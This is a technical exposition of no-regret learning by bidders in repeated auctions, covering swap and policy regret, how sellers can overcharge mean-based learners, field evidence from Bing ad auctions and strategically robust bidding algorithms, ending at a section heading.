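A buyer is a no-regret learner if her regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that her average regret per round approaches zero. Her regret is different from the seller's strategic regret.

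*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) requires a buyer to have low regret for every sequence of auctions and rival bids that does not depend on her bids. A single bid is a poor benchmark if her value changes from round to round, so Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, compare her with the best rule that assigns a bid to each possible value.

The best-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a version in which each bid has a weight of (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is the total payoff the bid would have earned so far, h is the largest possible payoff in a round and ε is the learning rate. The buyer picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight.

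Suppose the item is worth $3 to the buyer and she considers bids of $1, $2 and $3. If they win, these bids earn her $2, $1 and nothing, respectively. A bid's weight doubles for every dollar it would have earned, which corresponds to ε = 3 and makes the changes in weight visible within a few rounds.

| Round | Chance of bidding $1 | Chance of bidding $2 | Chance of bidding $3 | Highest rival bid | Payoffs of the three bids |
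|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | $1.50 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | $0.50 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 44% | 44% | 11% | $1.50 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 31% | 62% | 8% | $1.50 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 19% | 76% | 5% | | |

The full-value bid never earns anything, so its weight stays at 1 while the others grow. The buyer learns to shade without knowing anything about her rivals' values or about equilibrium. Over the four rounds she expects to earn $2.39. A constant bid of $2 would have earned $4, so her regret is $1.61, or about 40 cents a round.

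With a suitable learning rate, average regret over n rounds with k possible bids is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For these three bids and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 4 cents. The learning rate is then about 0.01, so the weights change much more slowly than in the table.

To update every weight, the buyer must know what each bid would have earned. She can calculate this if the exchange reveals the minimum winning bid, as Google promised to do. Otherwise she learns only the payoff of the bid she made, a setting computer scientists call bandit feedback. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) assumes bandit feedback because it resembles the information bidding software receives after a display auction.

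The algorithm EXP3 adapts multiplicative weights to bandit feedback. It divides each observed payoff by the probability of the bid that earned it, to make up for the rounds in which the buyer bid something else. It also occasionally tries a random bid. The best bound Hartline gives for it is 2.63h√(k ln k / n), or about 10 cents a round in the example.

A buyer needs some randomness to guarantee no regret, even with full feedback. If an opponent can predict the buyer's choice each round, he can make that choice earn 0 and every alternative earn 1. With two options, the buyer earns nothing, while sticking with one of them would have earned at least 1/2 per round on average. Always choosing the bid with the best record is predictable, so it doesn't guarantee no regret.

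### Mean-based and no-swap-regret learners

Suppose the rival in the table bids $0.50 in every round from the fifth on. A bid of $1 then earns $2 a round, and a bid of $2 earns $1. But the $2 bid starts $2 ahead in total payoff, so the $1 bid takes two rounds to catch up. If the first four rounds had repeated 250 times, the lead would be $500 and catching up would take 500 rounds.

Braverman and colleagues use the term "mean-based" for algorithms that depend on past totals in this way. Formally, whenever one bid's total payoff is more than γT below another's, the buyer picks the worse bid with probability at most γ, where γ approaches zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and common versions of EXP3 are mean-based. Buyers who use these algorithms react slowly, and a seller can exploit this to overcharge them.

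A buyer who always chooses the bid with the best record is mean-based but not no-regret. There are also no-regret learners who are not mean-based, including some who meet a stricter standard called swap regret:

Swap regret = max over f of Σ [u_t(f(b_t)) − u_t(b_t)],

where f is a rule that replaces each bid with some bid, possibly the same one.

Suppose the item is worth $4 to the buyer and the rival bids $0.50 in the mornings and $2.50 in the evenings, with equally many auctions in each. The buyer bids $2 in the mornings and $3 in the evenings, which earns her $1.50 on average. A constant bid of $1 would also earn $1.50, and constant bids of $2 or $3 would earn $1, so she has no ordinary regret. But she would average $2 if she replaced every $2 bid with $1, so her swap regret is 50 cents a round.

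A buyer who bids differently in the mornings than in the evenings shows that she can tell them apart. A no-swap-regret learner has to make full use of such information. Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour (2007) that does this by running a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each bid. The copy for $2 weights each round by the chance that the buyer bids $2 in it, so it learns what would have worked better in the rounds where she was likely to bid $2. The buyer then combines the copies' recommendations so that her chance of following the $2 copy equals her chance of bidding $2, and likewise for every other bid.

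### When the seller reacts

Ordinary and swap regret both treat the seller's reserves as given. This is misleading in the opening example, where the reserve depends on the buyer's last bid. The table compares three strategies, ignoring the first round. The benchmark for ordinary regret is the best rule that chooses a bid for each reserve, applied to the reserves the buyer actually faced.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Benchmark with the same reserves | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
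|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between 0 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Always bid 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always bid 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The buyer who always bids 0.4 earns the most but has the highest ordinary regret, higher even than a buyer who always bids 0 and never wins. Ordinary regret compares her earnings with what she would have earned by getting the same items for nothing, and does not account for the reserve rising as a result.

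A no-regret learner who can choose a different bid for each reserve eventually bids almost like the myopic buyer. When the reserve is 0, any positive bid adds to her regret, so she must learn to bid almost nothing, and when it is 0.9, she must learn to bid 0.9. Her average payoff therefore approaches 0.55.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to deal with this problem. Let u_t(b_1, …, b_t) be the payoff in round t when the seller and rivals respond to all the buyer's bids so far. Then

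Policy regret = max over b of Σ u_t(b, …, b) − Σ u_t(b_1, …, b_t).

The first sum is what the buyer would have earned by bidding b from the start, with everyone else reacting to those bids. In the example, the best constant bid is 0.4, and no rule based on the reserve does better. Policy regret therefore ranks the three strategies correctly.

Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can lower her ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. If a low bid leads the seller to set a reserve above the item's value, a buyer who keeps bidding low earns nothing but has no regret, since no other bid would have earned anything at that reserve.

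The same conflict arises outside auctions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any single round by refusing to cooperate. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 a round, but their ordinary regret grows in proportion to T. Players without ordinary regret end up refusing to cooperate and earn 0.2.

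### When a buyer can avoid policy regret

No learning algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every possible seller. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent whose later behavior depends only on the player's first move. In auction terms, suppose the buyer makes a particular bid in the first round with probability p. If she makes it, the seller never sells to her again. If she makes any other bid, she gets every later item free. With items worth 1, her expected policy regret is about p a round, and nothing she does later can reduce it. Her ordinary regret is zero after the first round, because all bids then earn the same.

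The problem disappears if the opponent's memory is short. An opponent has m-bounded memory if his behaviour depends only on the learner's last m moves. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can then repeat each bid for a batch of rounds and give an ordinary no-regret algorithm only the batch's average payoff. Earlier bids affect at most the first m rounds of a batch, and in the rest the learner sees how the opponent responds to the repeated bid.

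In the example, m is 1. With batches of 100 rounds, a bid of 0 earns an average of at most 0.01 per round, a bid of 0.9 earns about 0.1, and a bid of 0.4 earns about 0.6, so the buyer soon settles on 0.4. Longer batches give more accurate averages but fewer of them. When the buyer has a fixed list of bids and uses EXP3 with the best batch length, policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

In more complicated settings, an opponent's short memory is not always enough to make efficient learning possible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face. They show that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent's way of responding changes over time. Even if the opponent has a short memory and a fixed way of responding, learning is still hard when the learner has very many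 strategies. They achieve policy regret of order √T by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies.

Liu and colleagues object that bounded memory may be too strict an assumption. One unusual bid can change a rival's next bid, which changes the buyer's own next bid, and so on, so the effects can last far longer than m rounds even if each player remembers only a few rounds.

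### Naive and sophisticated buyers

Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues classify buyers in a repeated first-price mechanism they designed as naive or sophisticated. Naive buyers are either myopic or no-regret learners, while sophisticated buyers either look far enough ahead or have no policy regret.

| Buyer | What she relies on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | The current round's rule and a view of rivals' bids | Naive |
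| k-lookahead | The rule for the next k rounds and trust that the seller will keep to it | Sophisticated if k is large enough |
| No-regret, including no-swap-regret | Her own past payoffs, and past minimum winning bids if she sees them | Naive |
| No-policy-regret | Her own past payoffs, provided that reactions to old bids fade | Sophisticated |

A buyer can therefore be sophisticated without understanding the mechanism. In the opening example, a planner who knows the rule and a learner who tries each bid for long enough both arrive at a bid of 0.4.

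How far ahead a buyer must look to count as sophisticated depends on the mechanism. In the single-buyer mechanism of Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, one round is enough. With n buyers, the required number of rounds, k, is proportional to n and also depends on a parameter ε, which the seller sets lower to guarantee more revenue. At ε = 1/2, k is about 1,800n, so with ten buyers, an advertiser in a thousand auctions a day would have to plan 18,000 rounds, or 18 days, ahead. The formula comes from a worst-case proof, so less foresight may be enough in practice. But buyers who look ahead only 100 rounds, for example, do not meet the definition, and the revenue guarantee does not cover them.

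The learners compare their results with those of a limited set of bidding rules. These rules can depend on the buyer's current value, her standing with the seller, how many buyers have each standing and how many recent auctions ended without a sale. The mechanism can lower a buyer's standing permanently, so early experiments could do her as much harm as the first bid in the impossibility proof. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues therefore suggest that the seller reset everyone's standing once, after an initial period. During that period, a buyer can try each rule for a while and then keep the best one, provided that the set of rules is small and her rivals do not react to the distant past.

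### Do real bidders have low regret?

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) provide the best-known field evidence in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, a study of search advertising on Microsoft's Bing. They chose nine advertiser accounts in one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and examined all the accounts' ads for one week. Bing used a generalised second-price auction, in which advertisers compete for several positions and pay, for each click, the lowest bid that would have kept their position. Bidding one's full value is not always best in this format, unlike in a second-price auction for a single item.

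Regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, which the researchers could not observe. They therefore looked for the value that made her regret as small as possible. For every alternative bid, they calculated how many more clicks it would have brought over the week and how much more it would have cost, with the rivals' bids unchanged. If ΔP is the change in clicks and ΔC the change in cost, a value v is consistent with regret of at most ε if

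v · ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

for every alternative bid. Nekipelov and colleagues call the pairs of v and ε that satisfy this the rationalizable set.

For example, suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $200. A higher bid would have brought 150 clicks for $350, so she regrets not bidding higher if a click is worth more than $3 to her. A lower bid would have brought 60 clicks for $60, so she regrets not bidding lower if a click is worth less than $3.50. She therefore has some regret whatever a click is worth. Her regret is smallest at a value of about $3.22, where she earned $122 a day and either alternative would have earned $133, a relative regret of about 8%.

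In the Bing accounts, about 30% of the ads had almost no regret, or even negative regret, meaning the changing bids did better than any fixed bid would have. For the other 70%, relative regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid for many of these ads. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values, and advertisers tended to shade slightly more on ads with higher regret.

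Many of the ads in the study earned well below what a fixed bid would have earned, so Braverman and colleagues are generous in citing it as showing that bidding on Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning. The sample is also small, and the study's researchers chose accounts that were likely to use bidding algorithms.

A more basic objection is that the method can find a value to fit many kinds of behaviour. Suppose an advertiser picks a bid at random and never changes it. If each additional click costs more than the last, as Nekipelov and colleagues assume, there is always some value for which her bid was the best fixed bid, so she appears to have no regret even though she has learned nothing. Low regret is therefore better evidence of learning when the bids varied. Of the two ads the study shows in detail, the one with lower regret had the more stable bids. The method also assumes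 that a click's value stayed the same all week. If it changed, the estimated value and regret could both be wrong.

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, later applied the method to 120 bidders in an experiment. Only one bidder had more than one value that minimised regret, so the method usually gives a single estimate, though not necessarily the right one. Hartline reports that a later version by Nisan and Noti, which treats values with lower regret as more likely, made better predictions than classical models on several sets of experimental data. He also reports that Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) used regret to predict how bidders in online ad auctions would behave after a change such as a shift in supply, and did so more accurately than standard econometric methods. These predictions are stronger evidence than a good fit to past bids, because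 a wrong model can fit past bids but is less likely to predict behaviour after a change.

None of these tests measures policy regret. The Bing method holds rivals' bids and the seller's reserves fixed. In the opening example, it would therefore assign a regret of 0.4 a round to the buyer who always bids 0.4, whatever the item was worth to her. Some of the bidders who appear to be poor learners may thus be sophisticated.

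## How a seller can overcharge buyers who follow past averages

Mean-based learners are slow to give up a bid that once paid well. Braverman and colleagues showed how a seller can exploit this delay to earn more than the Myerson revenue, so the buyer's learning raises the seller's revenue.

The model has a single buyer, who draws a new value each round from a known distribution. She finds out what a bid costs only after making it, and she learns separately for each value she might have. The model also applies to a group of buyers with fixed values, one of whom arrives at random each round, if the seller cannot tell them apart. The example is easier to follow with a group of buyers.

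The example has three buyers, one of whom turns up each round. The first values the item at 1/4 and turns up half the time. The other two value it at 1/2 and 1, and each turns up a quarter of the time. Expected welfare is 1/2 a round. A price of 1/4 always sells, a price of 1/2 sells half the time and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time. Each price brings in 1/4 a round on average, which is the Myerson revenue. Over 1,200 rounds, expected welfare is 600 and the best fixed price earns 300 on average.

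### Free items, then high prices

In each round, the seller lets a buyer bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the last 600. The table shows what a bid of 1 would earn each buyer if she turned up in every round. A buyer who turns up a quarter of the time gains and loses a quarter as much, but she changes her bid at the same point.

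| Buyer's value | Total gain by round 600 | Loss per round after that | When she stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | 3/4 | Round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 1/2 | Round 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |

From round 601 to round 800, whoever turns up pays 1, which brings in 200. In the last 400 rounds, only the two buyers with higher values still buy. One or the other turns up in half of those rounds, adding another 200. The total is 400, or T/3 for a game of T rounds, which is a third more than the best fixed price earns.

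The value-1/2 buyer pays twice what the item is worth to her in every round from 601 on. She still ends with no regret, because her payoff is zero, the same as a constant bid of 0 would have earned. If she had stopped after round 600, she would have kept the whole 300. Even copying the value-1/4 buyer would have left her with 200. Neither alternative counts toward ordinary regret, which is measured only against bids that never change.

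No-regret learning protects a player better in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, than it protects the buyer in this auction. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, explain that in a zero-sum game, an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can earn at most the game's usual value plus the learner's regret. With a well-chosen learning rate, that regret is on the order of √T, which is negligible per round in a long game. In the auction, the seller controls what every bid earns except a bid of 0, so having no regret guarantees the buyer only a payoff of about zero, and the seller's extra revenue can grow in proportion to T.

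### Taking almost all the welfare

The scheme above earns 400 of the available 600. Another 50 is lost because the value-1/4 buyer stops buying at round 800, and the value-1 buyer keeps the remaining 150. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can capture nearly all of this 200 by adding options that open one after another. Each option gives the buyer nothing at first, then gives her the item free for a while, and then charges her 1 for it until the end.

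In the example, the seller could use the following schedule with 17 options. The later options follow the same pattern, each with a shorter free period than the one before.

| Option | Free period (share of all rounds) | Costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% to 10% | From 10% |
| Second | 13.3% to 22% | From 22% |
| Third | 24.9% to 32.4% | From 32.4% |

The value-1/4 buyer gains 1/4 a round from the first option while it is free, then loses 3/4 a round. Her total gain falls to zero at the 13.3% mark, just as the second option becomes free, so she switches and the cycle repeats. She pays a price of 1 in a quarter of the rounds, so her average price equals her value. The value-1/2 buyer stays with the first option until the 16.7% mark, when the second option's total gain overtakes the first's. By the end, she has also paid what her items were worth to her. The value-1 buyer never loses by paying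 1, so she stays with the first option and pays in 90% of rounds.

Revenue is about 0.45 per round, or 91% of expected welfare. With shorter free periods and more options, the seller can get as close to 100% as she likes. She cannot get more than 100%, because a no-regret buyer does at least about as well as he would if he never took part.

The seller fixes the whole schedule before the first round. A version with slightly different timing works for every distribution of values, so she does not need to know the distribution. Such a simple strategy is unusual. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that in general games, no efficient method finds the best way to exploit a learner, even one using a well-known algorithm.

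### A falling reserve for buyers who never overbid

These schemes work only if a buyer who values the item at 1/4 is willing to bid 1. In a first-price auction she has no reason to, because winning with a bid above her value always loses her money. Braverman and colleagues therefore also study learning buyers who never consider bids above their value, and find that the seller's best auction against them is a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time.

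In the example, the seller sets a reserve of 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and 1/4 for the other 800. Buyers can bid 1/4 or 1/2, and a winner pays her bid.

- The value-1/4 buyer bids 1/4 throughout and wins in the last 800 rounds. She turns up in half of them, so she pays 100 in total.
- The value-1/2 buyer gains nothing by winning at 1/2. Once the reserve falls, a bid of 1/4 earns her 1/4 a round, and she switches to it at once. She also pays 100 in total.
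- The value-1 buyer gains 1/2 a round by bidding 1/2, so this bid has a lead of 200 when the reserve falls. A bid of 1/4 would then earn her 3/4 a round. It catches up by 1/4 a round and draws level only in round 1,200. She therefore bids 1/2 to the end and pays 150.

Revenue is 350, or 7T/24. (The seller can charge slightly less than the bid so that otherwise indifferent buyers buy.) The value-1 and value-1/2 buyers both win whenever they turn up, but the first pays 1/2 on average and the second only 1/3. This would be impossible in an auction where honest bidding is optimal, because the value-1 buyer would pretend that her value was 1/2.

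Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer can also benefit when the seller exploits her learning, but their own example shows that she can. If the seller posted a fixed price of 1/2, revenue would be 1/4 a round and the buyers' expected payoff would be 1/8. The falling reserve raises these to 7/24 and 1/6, because more items are sold. The buyers would do better still with a fixed price of 1/4, which would give them an expected payoff of 1/4.

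### The most a seller can earn without overbidding

Braverman and colleagues use a linear program to find the highest revenue against buyers who never overbid. Suppose value v_i occurs with probability q_i. Let x_i be the share of rounds in which a buyer with this value gets the item, and u_i her average payoff. The seller's best revenue per round is the solution to

maximise Σ q_i (v_i x_i − u_i)

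subject to u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) x_j whenever v_j < v_i, with u_i ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1.

The sum is revenue, since each buyer pays what her items are worth to her minus her payoff. The constraint comes from three facts:

1. A no-regret buyer with value v_i earns at least about as much as she would by bidding v_j in every round.
2. That bid never costs her more than v_j when it wins, so each win would earn her at least v_i − v_j.
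3. The bid v_j would win at least as often as the buyer with value v_j does, because she never bids higher than that and lower bids never win more often.

If honest bidding had to be optimal, the constraint would be u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) x_j + u_j. The extra term u_j appears because a buyer who pretends to have value v_j also gets the payoff of a buyer with that value. In the falling-reserve auction, the value-1/2 buyer earns 1/6 a round by switching to the lower bid in time. The value-1 buyer would earn 1/2 + 1/6 by copying the value-1/2 buyer, but a no-regret learner compares her results only with constant bids, so the seller can leave her with 1/2. The buyer has value 1 a quarter of the time, so this saves the seller an average of 1/24 a round, which is the difference between 7/24 and the Myerson revenue of 1/4. The program's solution for this example is 7/24, so no other auction of this kind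 earns more.

The limit holds for any no-regret buyer who never overbids, but the seller can be sure of reaching it only if the buyer is also mean-based. The limit also depends on the rule that a higher bid wins at least as often as a lower one. Braverman and colleagues prove that without this rule, the seller can again take almost all the welfare by offering many options at each price and opening and closing them at different times.

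The program's solution can be both far above the Myerson revenue and far below the welfare. Suppose values lie between 1 and H, and a buyer's value is at least v with probability 1/v. Then every fixed price in this range earns 1 on average.

| Average per round | Growth with H | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson revenue | Constant | 1 |
| Best revenue if buyers never overbid | log log H | At most 3.7 |
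| Expected welfare | log H | 14.8 |

A seller who can induce overbidding could therefore earn about four times as much as one who cannot, and almost 15 times as much as one who sets a fixed price. Gaps this large occur only when a few buyers have extremely high values.

### Several buyers

With several buyers, a seller who wants to capture all the welfare must also find out who values the item most, which she can learn only from the options they pick. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues designed an auction that does this in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, for mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

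The auction runs in phases. Each phase has one option for each possible value, and a buyer who picks an option bids that amount in a second-price auction. In the second half of the phase, the winner also pays a surcharge of twice the difference between the two highest bids. If the winner bids her value of 1/2 and the next-highest bid is 1/4, she pays 1/4 in the first half and 3/4 in the second. Her average payment is 1/2, equal to her value.

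At the end of each phase, every option moves up to the next possible value. An option brings a buyer gains while it corresponds to values below hers and losses once it corresponds to values above hers. When an option reaches her value, it therefore has the best record, or ties for it. She picks it, gains in the first half of the phase and loses that gain in the second. When the phase ends, the next option moves up to her value.

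The first few phases build up these gains and do not always give the item to the right buyer. With three possible values and 300 phases, this costs the seller at most about 1% of the welfare. Cai and colleagues call the auction fairly impractical and do not mean it as a guide for sellers.

They had less success with several buyers who never overbid:

- The natural extension of the linear program adds the condition that only one buyer can win each item. Its constraints are necessary, but some outcomes that satisfy them are impossible to achieve.
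- The natural extension of the falling-reserve auction gives the item to a random bidder among those who meet the reserve. With two buyers, other auctions sometimes earn more.
- When buyers can bid only amounts that are possible values, the average of two achievable outcomes is not always achievable. No linear program over these outcomes can then describe exactly what the seller can do.

Cai and colleagues therefore leave open what the best auction is in this case, and whether a simple one comes close.

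### Values that follow no distribution

An advertiser's values may drift or change suddenly, which can make the schedule for a single buyer fail badly. Suppose a buyer values the item at 1/4 in rounds when a buyer with that value would get it free, and at 0 in all other rounds. She would take the free items and never pay.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers*, designed a scheme that gives the seller almost all the welfare even if an adversary chooses the values. In their simplest case, the values are 1 and 2. One option always offers the item for slightly less than 2, say 1.8. The seller also offers a series of temporary options, one at a time. Each is free for the first tenth of its duration, costs 1 for the next eight tenths and costs 2 for the last tenth.

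A buyer with value 1 gains from a temporary option at the start, breaks even in the middle and loses her gain at the end, so she pays 1 on average. More importantly, she pays exactly 1 in most rounds, so the seller loses little even if her value changes at a bad time for the seller. When the buyer's value is 2, she would gain more per round from a temporary option than from the permanent one. But the permanent option has been accumulating gains since the first round, and each temporary option lasts only about 11% of the time that has already passed, which is too short for its total gain to catch up.

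For values between 0 and 1, the seller can limit her loss to about ε a round with on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε³ options. Deng and colleagues prove that she needs at least on the order of 1/ε options. Schemes with many options take longer to work because buyers need time to try each one. The buyer must also evaluate every past round at each value the buyer might have, including rounds in which the buyer's value was different. An algorithm that, for each value, records only the rounds in which that value occurred may behave differently when values follow a pattern.

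If buyers never overbid, a seller who knows only that values lie between 1 and H can set a reserve price that falls by a constant percentage each round until it reaches 1. When values come from a fixed distribution, this guarantees her a share of welfare on the order of log log H / log H. Knowing the distribution would not let her guarantee a share of a higher order. When an adversary chooses the values, Deng and colleagues have the seller draw a random reserve each round instead, which guarantees a share of 1/(1 + log H), or about 7% if H is a million. This guarantee also holds against a fully strategic buyer, so here the seller gains nothing from the buyer's learning.

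### Would buyers keep overpaying?

Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that it looks irrational to keep paying more than an item is worth, but they argue that this is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A learner who suddenly faces high prices cannot tell whether they are an anomaly or will last. Most standard learning algorithms are also mean-based.

This is a good defence of the falling-reserve result, where the value-1 buyer still profits from every purchase and her mistake is to miss a lower price that might have been temporary. It is less convincing for the schemes that rely on overbidding, because a buyer needs no forecast to avoid bidding above her value. In the example, the two buyers with lower values would lose nothing by avoiding such bids, since they end up with a payoff of zero anyway.

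The next table shows what the seller would earn over 1,200 rounds if she were wrong about the buyers. The myopic buyers see each round's prices and buy whenever the lowest price is no higher than their value.

| Seller's method | Mean-based buyers | Mean-based buyers who never overbid | Myopic buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Free, then a price of 1 | 400 | 150 | 150 |
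| 17 options | 545 | 270 | 95 |
| Falling reserve | 350 | 350 | 300 |

Both schemes that rely on overbidding earn less than a fixed price if buyers refuse to overbid. The falling reserve never earns less than a fixed price in this example, partly because 1/4 and 1/2 both happen to be optimal fixed prices.

Buyers might also change their algorithm. If an advertiser restarts her bidding software, or if it gives more weight to recent rounds, the early gains no longer influence her bids. If all three buyers restarted at round 601, the free-then-expensive scheme would earn little more than 150. A referee for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper by Deng and colleagues, raised a similar objection, that a buyer not restricted to mean-based learning can easily do better.

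The seller also takes a risk by giving items away first and collecting later. In the free-then-expensive scheme, she catches up with the best fixed price only at round 800, so she earns less than that price would have brought her if the buyers leave earlier. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), which studies similar schemes for paying someone who learns how hard to work, points out that all known results of this kind assume a known number of rounds. Even limited uncertainty about that number reduces the gain.

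The seller needs to know that a buyer's algorithm is mean-based, but not which mean-based algorithm it is. She cannot learn this from the Bing study, which measured regret and, as Cai and colleagues note, made no claim about particular algorithms. Some no-regret algorithms prevent this exploitation altogether, and Zhao shows that even multiplicative weights does so if the buyer feeds it different information.

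Research on other games also suggests that knowing only that an opponent has no regret is not enough. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a player who knows only this, and does not know the learner's payoffs, cannot steer the learner to the Stackelberg outcome, which is the best result the player could get by committing to a strategy in advance. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a player who receives advice about the learner's algorithm, and the paper uses the Stackelberg strategy as a robust benchmark. That strategy is optimal against no-swap-regret learners but may not be optimal against others. In an auction with one buyer, it amounts to posting the Myerson price, which earns 300 in the example whatever kind of buyer the seller faces.

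## Bidding algorithms that hold the seller to the one-shot optimum

A seller can earn more than the Myerson revenue from a mean-based buyer. Some no-regret algorithms prevent this, and the seller can then do no better than to post the Myerson price in every round.

Such algorithms have a property known as strategic robustness. A bidding algorithm has it if, whatever reserves the seller sets over T rounds,

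expected revenue ≤ T × Myerson revenue + g(T),

where g(T) grows more slowly than T. The limit must hold even if the seller knows the algorithm and the distribution of values.

Robustness is easy to achieve alone but hard to combine with low regret. A buyer who always bids 0 never pays anything, so nobody can overcharge her. But she also wins nothing when the reserve is positive, and her regret is high.

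### Low regret does not prevent overcharging

*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a seller can overcharge even a buyer with negative regret. In its example, the buyer draws a new value between 1/8 and 1 each round. For any v from 1/8 to 3/4, the value is at least v with probability 1/(8v), so a price of v earns 1/8 a round on average, which is the Myerson revenue. The buyer can bid 0, 1/8 or 1/4. The seller sets a reserve of 1/4 for the first half of the rounds and 1/8 for the second half.

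In the first half, the buyer bids 1/4 if her value is above 1/4 and 0 otherwise. In the second half, she bids 1/8 if her value is at most 1/2 and 1/4 if it is higher. The seller earns 1/8 a round in the first half and 5/32 in the second. The average is 9/64, which is 12.5% more than the Myerson revenue.

The buyer's payoff averages 0.186 a round, compared with 0.176 for the best fixed rule. She does better because she changes her bid at the right moment when her value is between 1/4 and 1/2, which a fixed rule cannot do. When her value is above 1/2, she only matches the best fixed bid, and in the second half she pays twice the reserve. Her regret is summed over both value ranges, so the overpayment is not visible in it.

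### Acting as if one's value were different

When her value is above 1/2, this buyer would do better to bid as she does when it is 0.4, because she would win just as often and pay 1/16 less on average in those rounds. Those rounds are a quarter of the total, so the mistake costs her 1/64 per round overall, which is exactly the seller's gain over the Myerson revenue.

Braverman and colleagues designed the first no-regret algorithm that avoids such mistakes. It resembles Blum and Mansour's method for avoiding swap regret, but it compares values instead of bids. The buyer's value-swap regret is what she would have gained if, whenever she had one value, she had bid as she did when she had another.

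Suppose that a buyer with value v_i gets the item in a share x_i of rounds and pays p_i a round on average. If she had acted as if her value were v_j, she would have received the item in a share x_j of rounds and paid p_j. Having no value-swap regret therefore means that

v_i x_i − p_i ≥ v_i x_j − p_j

for every pair of values, up to an error that vanishes as T grows. Now imagine a single auction that asks the buyer for her value and, if she reports v_i, gives her the item with probability x_i for an expected payment of p_i. The inequality says that honesty is her best policy in this auction. She also does not expect a loss, since she has no regret towards bidding 0. Myerson's theorem therefore limits the revenue of the imagined auction, which equals the seller's average revenue in the repeated one. In terms of the linear program for buyers who never overbid, the inequality restores the term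 u_j, whose absence let the seller earn more.

The algorithm works even if the buyer sees only the result of her own bid. But it learns slowly when values can be any number in a range, because the buyer must divide the range into many small intervals and compare them. With the best choice of intervals, both her regret and the seller's excess revenue can be of order T^(7/8). Over a million rounds, this is about 178,000, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order √T (ignoring constants).

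### Choosing what share of values gets each bid

In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) found a faster method that does not compare values with each other. It never assigns a lower bid to a higher value, so the buyer only has to decide what share of her values should get each bid.

Suppose first that the only positive bid is b. The buyer bids b when her value is in the top share q of its distribution, and 0 otherwise. Let V(q) be the cutoff value. For example, if values are uniform on [0, 1] and q is 0.3, V(q) is 0.7.

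If the reserve is b, raising q slightly adds wins at values close to V(q), each worth V(q) − b to the buyer. This gain is the slope, or gradient, of her expected payoff with respect to q. V(q) falls as q rises, so the slope falls too and the payoff is concave. A learner that moves uphill in small steps therefore can't get stuck at a minor peak. If the buyer chose the cutoff value directly, her payoff might not be concave, because the slope would also depend on how many values lie near the cutoff.

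Gradient ascent takes such steps. After each round, the buyer adds a small multiple η of the slope to q. If this takes q outside the allowed range, she moves it back to the nearest allowed point. When the reserve is 0, both bids win and the slope is −b, so q falls.

A buyer with K positive bids to choose from tracks, for each bid, the share of her values at which she would bid that amount or more. She raises the share for the lowest winning bid if the cutoff value exceeds that bid. She lowers the shares for all higher bids, since with these she would have paid more than necessary, and does not change the shares for losing bids.

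In the example of Cai, Luo and colleagues, the buyer eventually bids 1/4 for half of her values while the reserve is 1/4. Once the reserve drops to 1/8, the share of values for which she bids 1/4 falls by η/8 a round. Kumar and colleagues recommend a step size η of 0.001 for a million rounds, so the share reaches zero after 4,000 of the remaining 500,000 rounds. A mean-based buyer with a value above 3/8 would keep bidding 1/4 to the end. The table gives averages per round and ignores short periods of adjustment.

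| Buyer | Payoff | Regret | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bids 0 | 0 | 0.176 | 0 |
| Mean-based | 0.176 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Switches only for values up to 1/2 | 0.186 | −0.010 | 0.141 |
| Gradient ascent on shares | 0.201 | −0.025 | 0.125 |

### Why the revenue cannot exceed Myerson's

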